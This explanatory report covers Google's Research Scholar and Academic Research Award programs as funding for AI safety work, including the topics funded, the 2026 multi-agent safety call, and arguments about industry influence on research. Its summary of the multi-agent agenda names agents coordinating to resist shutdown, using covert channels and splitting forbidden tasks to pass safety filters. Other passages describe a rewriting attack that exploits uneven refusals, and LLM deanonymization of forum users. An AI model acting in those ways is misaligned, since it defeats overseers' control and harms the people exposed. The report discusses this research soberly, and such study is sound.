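# Google's Research Scholar Program and academic awards as funding for AI safety research

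## How Google's faculty awards work and what safety research they have funded

Google funds computing research by university professors. Most of the grants are small, cover about a year of work and go to the university as gifts, without a research contract. Since 2021 the company has run two main programs: the Research Scholar Program, for professors early in their careers, and the Google Academic Research Awards (GARA), for professors at any stage. Some of the money has paid for research on AI safety, a loose term for preventing harm from AI systems. This includes alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), defending AI systems against attackers, and preventing misuse. People also use the term for protecting internet users from scams or harassment, even when no AI is involved. Google's calls for proposals mix all of these topics, so a grant for "safety"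 may have little to do with alignment.

### Gifts and contracts

A university usually pays a professor's salary, at least for the teaching year, but not the running costs of a research group. The professor has to raise money for doctoral students' stipends and tuition, postdoctoral researchers, equipment, computing and travel. Much of that money comes from government agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, and some comes from companies and foundations. A former professor at Duke and UC San Diego, writing for Google about another of its faculty awards, called industry and government money crucial to their career. That career included advising nearly 50 master's and doctoral students.

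Companies mostly fund university research in one of two legal forms. In sponsored research, the company and the university sign a contract that fixes the work, the reporting and often the ownership of results. The university normally adds a charge for overhead, meaning a share of its building and administration costs. An unrestricted gift supports a researcher's work with no legally required result, report or rights in return. Professors still describe a project to win the gift, and Google chooses quite carefully whom to fund. Google also tells universities not to spend its awards on overhead, according to Google Research's *Google Academic Research Awards*, so nearly all of a small gift can reach the research group.

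### From the Faculty Research Awards to GARA

Google's first large program of this type, the Faculty Research Awards, ran for about 15 years before Google replaced it in 2020. *Exploring New Ways to Support Faculty Research* (Johnson, 2020) reports that it funded more than 2,000 academics at roughly 400 universities. Professors could request up to $150,000, but most awards covered one graduate student's basic expenses for a year, according to eWeek's *Google Names 2014 Summer Research Award Winners*. In one 2013 round, Google funded 105 of 550 proposals.

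The Research Scholar Program narrowed eligibility to professors within seven years of their PhD. Each professor could apply up to three times and receive one award, according to Google Research's *Frequently asked questions*. Google set a flat amount for each region based on student tuition, up to $60,000. In the first cohort, in 2021, 86 researchers shared 77 awards, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Announces Recipients Of Research Scholar Program 2021*.

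*Beyond the Research Scholar program* (Gardner, August 2025) reports that the program gave nearly $23 million over five years to 400 projects and 430 researchers in 75 countries. That averages about $57,500 a project, close enough to the cap that most recipients must have received nearly the maximum. Gardner also announced $4.7 million for 87 researchers on 81 projects, and said that Google was shifting its focus from individual faculty to "the entire research ecosystem".

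The 87 recipients were almost certainly the 2025 cohort, though the announcement doesn't make clear whether they were new or were earlier recipients getting a second payment. The 2025 section of Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients* also has 81 projects (though 89 names, two more than Gardner's figure), and the rules didn't allow second awards. The timing also fits, since AoIR's *Google Research Scholar Program*, a copy of the call sent to a mailing list of internet researchers, lists a January 2025 deadline and decisions by June. The five yearly lists total about 400 projects, so the $4.7 million is probably part of the $23 million.

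The program has probably ended, though Google has never explicitly said so. The last known call had a January 2025 deadline, and Gardner has announced a change of focus.

Gardner gave a $20 million fund for AI and science at Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, as an example of the new direction. In October 2026, Johnson announced $36 million from Google.org for 17 organizations working on climate and health (*17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, 2026). The average grant is about $2.1 million, roughly 37 times the average Research Scholar award. An assistant professor who needs one student's stipend seems an unlikely applicant for that kind of funding.

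GARA, which Google launched in 2024, remains the closest substitute. Its first round supported 95 projects led by 143 researchers, with up to $150,000 each (Gardner and Grainger, 2024, *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners*). In 2025, Google announced a smaller round of 56 projects and 84 researchers, with a maximum of $100,000. GARA reserves no money for new professors, who now compete with senior colleagues.

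### What happens to an application

In each GARA round, Google publishes a set of calls on topics it has chosen and accepts no proposals outside them. One of the 2025 calls, Google Research's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, was for work in which frontier AI (the most capable current models) was central. Google asked for proposals on preventing attackers from misusing AI, better tools and benchmarks, and new protective uses of AI, such as finding software vulnerabilities or stopping fraud. The call mentioned alignment once, alongside watermarking, as an example of a safeguard that researchers might improve. A companion call from Google Research covered online trust and safety more broadly, from hate speech to hardware security, for work in which frontier AI was not the main subject.

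Applicants then had about five weeks, from 18 June to 23 July 2025, to send a three-page proposal and a two-page CV. Google staff scored it under four headings, which Google set out in its 2025 guide for applicants:

- the record of the professor, including community engagement and open-source work
- the merit of the research, which includes its fit with Google's current areas of interest
- the clarity and feasibility of the proposal
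- its agreement with Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on how it develops AI, where a proposal gains by advancing the principles and not merely by avoiding a breach

Fit with the company therefore counts in the choice of topics, the score for research merit and the score for the principles. Google can still fund work on subjects that are awkward for it. One 2025 award went to Z. Berkay Celik of Purdue University for a study of deceptive monetization on YouTube, which Google owns. But a professor whose question interests nobody at Google cannot win an award, and Google warns applicants that they may not get feedback on why a proposal failed.

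Google notifies successful applicants in the autumn. It pays the university, or at most two universities for a joint project, and expects the money to last about a year. After that payment, Google has no formal control over the gift. According to Google's *Application Companion* for 2026, gifts carry "no legal requirements once a project is selected for funding", so even the applicant's plan for sharing data and code is only a statement of intentions.

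Google pairs each recipient with a research sponsor, an employee who offers advice and connects them with the company's researchers. Anil Ufuk Batmaz of Concordia University, a Research Scholar recipient quoted by Gardner, said his sponsor was "always available for high-quality discussions" and called the project his group's most productive. The published terms don't give sponsors a say over findings. But recipients can have reasons to keep Google's goodwill, because the Research Scholar Program's one-award limit did not stop them from winning other Google awards. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich won a Research Scholar award in 2024 for work on privacy attacks and a GARA award in 2025 for work on language models' ability to infringe privacy. Renwen Zhang and Yi-Chieh Lee, in Singapore, won awards from both programs in 2025, each time for work on harm in people's relationships with AI.

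Some GARA calls work differently. Where a project has to use a particular Google product or method, Google usually does not make the award as an unrestricted gift. It scores such proposals partly on how well they use the product, and recipients must release the resulting software, models and other intellectual property as open source unless they agree otherwise with Google. In 2024, for example, Google invited work that applied Gemini, its main AI model, and its family of open models to problems in computer systems. Open-sourcing is a real obligation, though one that serves other researchers as well as Google. The link between products and contracts is also looser than the rule suggests. In 2026 Google offered gifts of $25,000 to $100,000 plus free computing for work on TPUs, its own AI chips, and *called the money unrestricted* all the same, according to a university lab's notice, *Unlock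 Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*

### What the awards have paid for

*Google Academic Research Award Program recipients*, from Google Research, lists the titles of all 56 GARA projects of 2025. Google sorted them into three calls. The finer division of the AI call below is this report's own and is based only on the titles.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI call: securing AI agents | 4 | Protecting agentic systems from manipulation (Vitaly Shmatikov, Cornell) |
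| AI call: misuse of AI, provenance and documentation | 4 | Auditing the risks of malign actors' use of generative AI (Jacob Shapiro and Kevin Greene, Princeton) |
| AI call: using AI for cybersecurity | 7 | AI support for analysing security logs (David Wagner, UC Berkeley) |
| AI call: using AI to protect people | 4 | Detecting sophisticated scams on a user's device (Gianluca Stringhini, Boston University, and Emiliano De Cristofaro, UC Riverside) |
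| AI call: making AI-written code secure | 1 | Security-aware code generation (See-Kiong Ng, National University of Singapore) |
| Trust, safety, security and privacy call | 26 | Scam reporting in the Pacific (Danielle Watson and Cassandra Cross, Queensland University of Technology) |
| Quantum neuroscience call | 10 | Quantum effects in brain organoids (Kenneth Kosik and Dirk Bouwmeester, UC Santa Barbara) |

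By this count, eight of the 56 projects (the top two rows) deal with the safety of AI systems themselves. At $100,000 each, they would have cost Google at most $800,000. Seven others use AI to defend ordinary software and networks, which would be useful even if AI systems posed no danger of their own. The boundary between these two groups is not sharp. For example, Arthur Gervais's project at University College London, on AI agents that generate exploits, is counted under cybersecurity but could also help people learn how dangerous such agents are.

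Five of the 26 titles in the trust and safety call are about chatbots or AI companions, including one on teenagers' use of companions and another on chatbots in mental health crises. Counting those five would bring the total to 13. Another six of the 26 are about scams. None of the 56 titles contains the word "alignment" or "interpretability" (the study of what goes on inside a model). The closest to alignment is probably Jinghui Chen's project at Pennsylvania State University on the safety of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) in AI agents.

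The Research Scholar lists reach further into technical safety, perhaps because that program had no narrow annual theme. In 2022 Google funded Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton for work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and Ryan Cotterell at ETH Zurich for work on understanding and controlling a model's internal representations by erasing concepts from them. The second is interpretability research in all but name. The 2024 cohort included three projects close to alignment or robustness:

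- Peter Henderson at Princeton, on the ability of AI agents to follow rules that resemble laws
- Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon, on fine-tuning large models so that they stay robust, meaning that they keep working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon, on aligning robots' behaviour with human preferences

In 2025, Chris Thomas at Virginia Tech and Zhecan Wang at UCLA won an award for research on safe and robust agents on the open web, and Varun Chandrasekaran at the University of Illinois won one for work on making language models unlearn concepts. These are serious topics, and several of the recipients are well known in the field. But safety projects are a small minority of the roughly 400 projects, which range from hash tables to blue whale songs. The project titles describe what professors planned to study, so they don't show what the funding produced.

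### The change of subject in 2026

In 2026 GARA's global open calls no longer included AI safety. Tel Aviv University's *Google Academic Research Awards (GARA)* (2026) lists two calls, "Early Fault-Tolerant Quantum Algorithms & Applications" and "Quantum Computing Security". Professors could apply from 26 June to 7 August for gifts of typically up to $100,000, with decisions due by 30 October, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Seeks University Proposals for Early Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing*. A professor who had planned to propose a second year of work on securing AI agents could not do so through these calls. Google had not promised to keep the topic, and because its gifts covered one year, it could drop the topic without cancelling any of them.

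Two weeks before those calls opened, a different part of the company, its main AI laboratory Google DeepMind, had announced much more money for AI safety. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the 11 June call, in which the laboratory and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with Wendy Schmidt; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems; and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google.org also supports the call.

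The concern behind it is that agents which behave well one at a time may still do harm as a group, particularly when they belong to different people or companies. The research agenda, in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four parts:

- realistic test environments in which researchers can study populations of agents without releasing them
- the science of agent networks, including how failures spread and how abilities emerge in a group that no member has alone
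- the infrastructure that agents rely on to identify each other, build reputations and make commitments
- oversight and control of agents already in use

Some of the agenda is directly about alignment and loss of control. It suggests testing whether groups of agents coordinate to resist shutdown, set up covert channels, or split a forbidden task into pieces that each pass a safety filter. It also invites extensions of AI control, a family of methods meant to keep a system's actions safe even if the system is trying to get around its overseers. None of the 2025 GARA titles relates as closely to the risks that alignment researchers worry about most.

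The awards are also larger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists awards of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one to two years. The full $10 million would fund ten awards of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Universities and other nonprofit research bodies anywhere in the world could lead a project, while companies could join only as partners. The funders looked for scientific quality, fit with the agenda, and "philanthropic fit", meaning a reason to think that commercial interests would leave the problem unsolved.

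The terms give the funders more control than Google has over a GARA gift. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call, funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts or grants and decides on each further year after a narrative and financial report. It caps overhead at 10% and normally leaves intellectual property with the recipient. No project may include lobbying or advocacy for particular legislation. The funders issued the call jointly, but a single funder, including Google, may pay for a given project and attach its own conditions. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the awardees in autumn 2026. No names had turned up by early December.

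## The case for accepting company grants

The best argument for accepting a gift from Google is the freedom it gives the researcher. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, a donor cannot take back a research gift (*Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee*, 2006, last revised in 2021). A professor with such a gift can switch from the proposed question to a better one, or publish a result that embarrasses Google, without breaking any agreement. The application terms also require a university that wins an award to confirm that it did not agree to do business with Google as a condition of the money.

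Professors' freedom to publish what they like is an advantage over company research contracts more than over government grants, which usually allow it too. The usual complaint about government grants is that there is too little money and it comes too slowly.

### Starting work sooner

Google's guide for applicants reprints passages from high-scoring applications. One applicant, who wanted to survey young people about AI, wrote that federal funding was "too slow to deploy in this rapidly changing environment". Another team had rebuilt an introductory programming course around AI assistants and wanted to measure how well students learned from it. They had no money for the graduate students who were due to run the study that autumn, and weren't sure it could go ahead without the award.

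The applicants' complaint is plausible, though they are not neutral sources, since they were asking for money and Google chose the passages. A study of how students learn with this year's AI tools loses much of its value if the funding arrives two years later. GARA takes a few months to decide, which is fairly quick, but this only helps professors whose idea comes at the right time of year and fits one of Google's topics.

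Public money has also become harder to get. New grants from the US National Science Foundation fell by about 25% in 2025, according to the University of California's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026). The university published that figure while defending a pay offer to its graduate employees, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage of funding.

John Dickerson of the University of Maryland and Nicholas Mattei of Tulane University used a Research Scholar award to build on a 2020 paper they had co-written, which called for fairness and explainability in hiring algorithms. The University of Maryland's *Dickerson Part of Google Award to Promote Diversity and Fairness* (2021) reports that Google gave them $60,000 in 2021 to study the problem in graduate admissions, using data from their own universities. They planned to study algorithms that decide, stage by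 stage, how to allocate a limited number of interviews. Such an algorithm can optimise for something that its users did not intend, or that hiring law forbids. They promised modest outputs: an open-source toolkit, preliminary studies and a white paper for policymakers. That seems a reasonable use of a small grant, though research on admissions software posed little risk to Google.

### Contact with Google's researchers

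Advice from a recipient's research sponsor could in principle be worth more than the money. People inside the company know which attacks its systems face and which defences have failed, which outsiders can't easily find out. For example, Flurry reports in *UGA computing professor wins Google Research Award to develop AI safety* that Ari Schlesinger of the University of Georgia won a 2025 award to develop and test an AI safety course for computing students. The course covers how to assess safety risks and design systems that avoid them, and a company that builds such systems could probably give useful advice on both.

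The evidence that sponsors improve research is weak. It consists mostly of testimonials like Batmaz's, which Gardner published in Google's announcement. The announcement would be unlikely to include a recipient whose sponsor was unresponsive.

### What the money buys at Berkeley

A PhD student at the bottom of Berkeley's research pay scale costs a grant about $60,700 a year. The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* lists half-time pay at that point as $2,995.63 a month from October 2025, or $35,948 over 12 months. Tuition, fees and health insurance for 2025–26 add $24,762. A student from outside California can cost another $15,102 in tuition, and one at the third of the six pay points costs about $5,800 more in wages. Computing, equipment and travel are extra. The University of North Carolina computer science department's *Student Compensation*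 (2023) gives a similar total of $65,879 for a research assistant in 2023–24.

The maximum Research Scholar award of $60,000 would therefore have paid for almost exactly one student for one year, if all of it had reached the professor. Google asks universities not to spend its awards on overhead, but Berkeley's policy is to charge a 10.5% administrative fee on all research gifts. That fee would reduce $60,000 to $53,700 and $100,000 to $89,500.

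A sponsored grant loses more. Berkeley adds overhead of 60.5% to the direct costs of sponsored research, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). But some costs are exempt. In its budgeting instructions, UCLA leaves graduate students' tuition and fee remission out of the sum on which it charges overhead. If Berkeley does the same, and health insurance counts as part of the remission, overhead applies only to the student's pay, which is about 59% of the cost. The sponsored grant needed is then:

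grant = sum left for research × (1 + 0.605 × share of spending that bears overhead)

| | $60,000 gift | $100,000 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Left after Berkeley's 10.5% fee | $53,700 | $89,500 |
| Pays for one student for | 10.6 months | 17.7 months |
| Sponsored grant that leaves the same sum, if all of it goes on the student | $72,900 | $121,600 |
| Sponsored grant that leaves the same sum, if all spending bears overhead | $86,200 | $143,600 |

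A sponsored grant has to be 22% to 44% larger than the gift to fund the same work. If Berkeley waived its fee, the gap would be 36% to 61%.

A grant that doesn't pay overhead benefits the professor, but it benefits the university less than it might seem. The project still uses buildings and staff that overhead would normally pay for, so the university has to find that money elsewhere. Fees on gifts also vary a lot. Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment* sets a standard charge of 20%.

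Low overhead isn't unique to company money. Schmidt Sciences (2026) also applies its 10% overhead cap to its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Google's awards can also be subject to a university's full overhead rate. For a 2026 Google.org call on AI for science, Jeff Warner, who directs sponsored projects at UC Irvine, told colleagues to budget for the campus's full 57% because Google, a for-profit company, was expected to issue the awards directly.

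### Projects that could embarrass Google

If gifts leave researchers free, some recipients should have used the money to criticise Google's products, and at least one has. Sharon Levy of Rutgers University won a 2024 GARA award to study selective refusal bias, a model's tendency to refuse a hateful request about one group of people but accept the same request about another.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 malicious requests with a blank for the target. They filled the blank with 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models were more likely to refuse when the target was, for example, Mexican or Jewish than when it was American or Taoist. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was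 men, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

Khorramrouz and Levy found that the gaps in a model's protection left even the protected groups exposed. They asked Llama to take hateful text that a model had agreed to write about one group and rewrite it about a group that the model had refused to target. Two human annotators judged that this worked in roughly 90% of 500 attempts. The gaps are therefore a problem even for readers who think a model should give extra protection to groups that face more abuse.

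Khorramrouz and Levy tested a safety filter that developers can adjust in Google's Gemini. Setting it to block only content that was highly likely to be unsafe, rather than turning it off, made no significant difference to how often Gemini complied with prompts known to be harmful. They didn't test the stricter settings, which might have worked better.

The paper's acknowledgements list "an unrestricted gift from Google" as part of its funding. So Google helped pay for research that found fault with its main AI model, and the researchers published it and named the funder. But the criticism was fairly mild. Most of the faults found in Gemini were also found in its rivals, Llama complied about twice as often as the others, and the researchers tried the rewriting attack only on Llama. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also an old model by the time the paper came out in October 2025.

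Celik's project on deceptive monetization is less awkward for Google than it sounds, because it targets people who abuse YouTube and the results should help the company catch them. Purdue University's *Celik earns Google Academic Research Award to study deceptive monetization* (2026) describes a plan to watch online communities where video creators swap tricks for making money dishonestly, classify the tricks, and link them to signs that YouTube could detect. Examples include fake videos of celebrities promoting frauds, and bots that imitate real viewers. No paper from the award had turned up by early December 2026.

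Celik's earlier work is better evidence of Google's tolerance. *Behind the Tube* (2022), which he wrote with Chu, Arunasalam and others, examined how people get round YouTube's rules on earning money from videos. It concluded that many of the methods could harm viewers, which does not reflect well on YouTube's enforcement. Google gave Celik the award three years later, so publishing a study of YouTube's weaknesses did not rule him out.

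In February 2026, Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich and its collaborators published a paper on the subject of his 2025 award, the threat that language models pose to privacy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of 338 users, at $1 to $4 each. About 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had linked to their real identities on their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who take care to stay anonymous.

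Lermen and colleagues concluded that pseudonyms no longer give people meaningful protection online, and doubted that AI companies could reliably block the use of their models to identify people. These conclusions are uncomfortable for every large AI developer, including Google, but the most pointed example involved its competitor Anthropic. The agent appeared to identify nine scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had released after removing some personal details. The acknowledgements don't mention Google, so the paper should not be counted as a result of the award.

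Of the three projects, only Levy's has clearly led to published criticism of a Google product with Google's money. This shows that a recipient can publish such criticism, but not how often recipients hold back or which critical proposals Google turned down.

### The hope of another award

The main objection is that the gift lasts only one year, so a recipient who wants another has a reason to stay on good terms with Google, even though the first came without conditions. Under the application terms, Google chooses the winners at its sole discretion. A professor who criticised Google and was then rejected without explanation might never know whether the two were connected. Professors could therefore soften a paper as a precaution, without anyone at Google asking them to.

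The personal contact that makes the awards attractive could add to this pressure. Google said it hoped its Research Scholar Program awards would encourage "long-term relationships" with new professors. An unflattering result about a company is harder to publish when a helpful colleague there has spent a year advising on the project. Recipients can also realistically hope for more money, since Tramèr and others have won awards from both programs.

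How much this matters depends on the professor's other funding. Five PhD students at the bottom of Berkeley's pay scale would cost about $304,000 a year, so a $100,000 award would cover less than a third of that, even before Berkeley's fee. Losing the chance of another award would be annoying, but the group would survive. For a new professor with one student and no other grant, the same award could be the entire research budget. The pressure is therefore strongest on the professors who would benefit most from the money.

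Tramèr has much less to lose. He has also won an award from Amazon, according to *Florian Tramèr*, his profile on the website of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences now funds him to design defences against prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. Because two competing companies and a philanthropy have supported him, he doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one of them. Although Eric Schmidt used to work at Google, the philanthropy makes its own decisions about whom to fund.

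Other funders can also help researchers refuse particular conditions. In the 2026 call on multi-agent safety, Google.org's money comes with open-source and open-access requirements. Applicants who decline these terms can still receive money from the other three funders, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*.

But this kind of diversity is easiest for established researchers. Schmidt Sciences lets junior professors apply to its Science of Trustworthy AI programme if they can show they are able to deliver, which may be hard without a track record. A first award from Google can help them build one. The safest plan for a new professor is probably to take the gift, use it to produce results that will convince other funders, and apply to them before the year is over. Because there are fewer new federal grants, that plan will sometimes fail, and the professor will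 then have a stronger reason to keep Google happy.

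## The case for refusing or limiting company grants

Even a professor who feels no pressure to please Google might have reasons to turn its money down. A respected researcher who accepts a company's award lends the company credibility, whatever the research finds. A company can also change what a whole field studies by choosing whom to fund, without changing anyone's mind. A professor who refuses an award withholds that credibility but can do very little alone about the make-up of the field.

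### Refusals after Timnit Gebru left Google

Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social effects of AI, applied for a Research Scholar award in late November 2020. He thought then that Google was building a strong AI ethics team, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a March 2021 CNN Business story. Timnit Gebru, who co-led that team, left Google in early December.

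Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. Gebru said Google fired her over an email to an internal mailing list, in which she complained about the company's lack of diversity and its review of a paper she had co-written about the risks of building ever-larger language models. She said managers had told her to withdraw the paper from a conference or take her name off it. Google said she had sent a list of demands as conditions for staying, and that it had accepted her resignation.

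In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the company on Twitter. A Google spokeswoman said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*.

On 10 March Google offered Stark $60,000 to study how companies are introducing AI meant to detect people's emotions. He declined "in solidarity with" Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues, and wrote that he might work with Google again once its leaders had addressed the harm. A Google spokesperson said the company had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that nobody had turned one down before.

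Some organisations refused money too. In early March the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an AI ethics conference, suspended Google as a sponsor for 2021. In VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, sponsorship co-chair Michael Ekstrand said the conference's executive committee had decided that the sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community". Gebru had helped to found the conference, but Ekstrand said she took no part in the decision. The suspension apparently did not cover DeepMind, another sponsor, which was also owned by Google's parent company.

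In May, three groups that support under-represented researchers ended their sponsorship relationship with Google in a joint statement (Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP, 2021). They also condemned the dismissal of April Christina Curley, which they considered a setback for recruiting Black engineers. They urged Google to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting.

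The refusals cost Google almost no money. Stark lost $60,000, which he could afford because his department had enough funding, and he acknowledged that many people couldn't do the same. The cost to the conference was probably modest. In a comment on Princeton CITP's blog post *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who has helped run several conferences, wrote that registration fees covered all of those conferences' core costs and that company money went on extras such as student travel grants. If FAccT worked the same way, students were the most likely to lose out. Stark's refusal also meant that Google did not pay for a study of the AI industry's conduct, the sort of work that critics of company funding want more of.

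Google put the ethics team under a new vice-president, Marian Croak, and reportedly revised its policies on diversity in hiring and on publishing research. But it had announced the results of its internal review on the day it fired Mitchell, before either Stark or FAccT acted, so their refusals can't have prompted the review. They may have added to the pressure on Google to carry out the changes. The Research Scholar Program went ahead as usual that year.

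The damage to Google's reputation was more noticeable. At a staff meeting, an employee asked about outside researchers who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, replied that one of the best ways to regain trust was to keep publishing leading research, including on responsible AI. A company trying to regain trust has reason to value being associated with independent professors, so a public refusal withholds something it wants. A private refusal, or one by a little-known professor, would withhold much less.

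### How choosing whom to fund can change a field

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies can distort research without asking anyone to do anything improper. A company funds scientists whose views or methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Those scientists then publish more, get promoted, review papers and train students. This process is called industrial selection, an idea Bak-Coleman and colleagues took from work on drug research.

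The classic case is a group of drugs that doctors gave in the 1980s to prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among cardiologists about how to test them. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

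Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker test. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed since before the companies hired him, kept his funding. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Several company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which suggests that they were honest but had used a poor method.

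Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty scientists compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each scientist's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. In each round:

1. Scientists run trials of whichever treatment they currently think is better, and the more productive ones run more trials.
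2. They update their beliefs, using Bayes' rule, on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Occasionally one scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy a productive one.

A company then pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes the worse treatment look better than it is by more than a set margin. Even small amounts of funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. The money produced more misleading results and led more new scientists to adopt the flawed methods. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could no longer select those whose methods favored the worse treatment.

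Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how each scientist's experiments will turn out. They built a second model, with 100 scientists, in which the company learns by trial and error whom to fund, and found that it could still disrupt the consensus. Their objection matters even less when a company selects by topic, because it can read the topic in the proposal.

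### A worked example with research topics

Google's calls select topics more than methods, so the risk is that a subject is neglected, not necessarily that research reaches a false conclusion. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers who each write two papers a year, 50 study harms caused by outside attackers and 50 study harms caused by a company's own product decisions. The company funds 25 of those who study attackers, which doubles the output of those 25. Universities then replace all 100 researchers, hiring in proportion to each topic's share of papers. The company again funds 25 people who study attackers.

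| | Researchers (attackers / product decisions) | Papers (attackers / product decisions) | Attackers' share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company funding | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 50% |
| Company funds 25 who study attackers | 50 / 50 | 150 / 100 | 60% |
| Next 100 posts, same funding | 60 / 40 | 170 / 80 | 68% |
| Company funds 25 on each topic instead | 50 / 50 | 150 / 150 | 50% |

The number of papers on product decisions stays at 100 when the company's money first arrives, then falls to 80 through hiring, even though nobody has changed their mind or suppressed a result. If the funding stayed the same, these papers' share of the total would shrink by a fifth at each turnover, from 50% to 40%, 32% and then about 26%. Funding both topics equally keeps the papers, and therefore the new posts, evenly split.

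One professor's refusal would make no difference here, because the company has 50 people to choose from for 25 grants and would fund someone else on the same topic. Selection is therefore a reason to change the mix of funders, but only a weak reason for any individual to decline a grant.

The example also probably overstates the effect. A Google award pays for roughly one student for a year or a little longer, which won't double the output of an established group. If each grant raised output by 20%, the attackers' share would rise to only 52% in the first year. Universities also hire for reasons other than the number of papers on a topic, and might deliberately look for someone in a neglected area.

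Public money can dilute the effect further. Dietterich wrote that taxes are the largest source of funding for university research in the United States. But much depends on how agencies award it. Suppose a public agency adds 20 grants to the first year of company funding, each worth two extra papers:

- If it rewards the researchers with the most papers, all 20 grants go to people the company already funds, and the attackers' share rises from 60% to 66%.
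- If it ignores papers that the company paid for, the two groups look equally productive. Ten grants go to each, and the share falls to 59%.
- If it gives all 20 to people who study product decisions, the share falls to 52%.

Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulation. Public funding based on productivity made the bias worse, while funding that disregarded company-paid work reduced it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, since a funder that chose at random weakened the company's influence in their model.

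### Are scams a distraction?

A company can also fund accurate research to draw attention away from harm that its product causes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which paid for research on exercise and obesity. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, and much of the research may have been good, but it encouraged people to think less about sugary drinks.

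O'Connor and Freeborn show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Someone who is sneezing might have a cold or hay fever. If they learn the pollen count is high, a cold becomes less likely, although pollen does nothing to prevent colds. Similarly, a reader who sees strong evidence that inactivity causes obesity will reasonably conclude that soda explains less of it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have done something similar by directing attention to users. They cite a Facebook study that attributed polarization more to users than to the algorithm. They also cite research funded or assisted by Google, Facebook and Twitter into labels that discourage people from sharing undesirable posts.

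Some of Google's choices in 2025 fit this pattern. According to the grants directory Granted AI, the trust and safety call's four priorities were scams, at-risk groups, frameworks for classifying harms, and digital literacy. Of the 46 safety and security projects Google funded that year, eight have titles about scams and six about literacy. Such work tends to treat criminals or users' lack of knowledge as the problem. Misinformation, which critics often blame on platform design, appeared in five of the 21 trust and safety titles on Google Research's list for 2024, but in none of the 2025 titles.

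There are innocent explanations for all of this. Scams are a huge problem. *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Richardson, 2025) cites a survey of 46,000 people in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year. Richardson runs Google's trust and safety work, so the company has experts who can advise on the subject. Research on scams can also reflect badly on the platforms that carry them. US government funders were retreating from misinformation research too, and Google may have wanted to avoid a political fight.

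Google's *Trust, Safety, Security, and Privacy Research* also invited proposals on subjects less comfortable for the company, such as targeted advertising, profiling and the effects of regulation. Several of the winning projects concern harm from chatbots. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Look to Maker Safer AI Through Google Awards* describes work on what could go wrong when people consult chatbots about their mental health, and notes that most popular chatbots are not trained to recognise a crisis.

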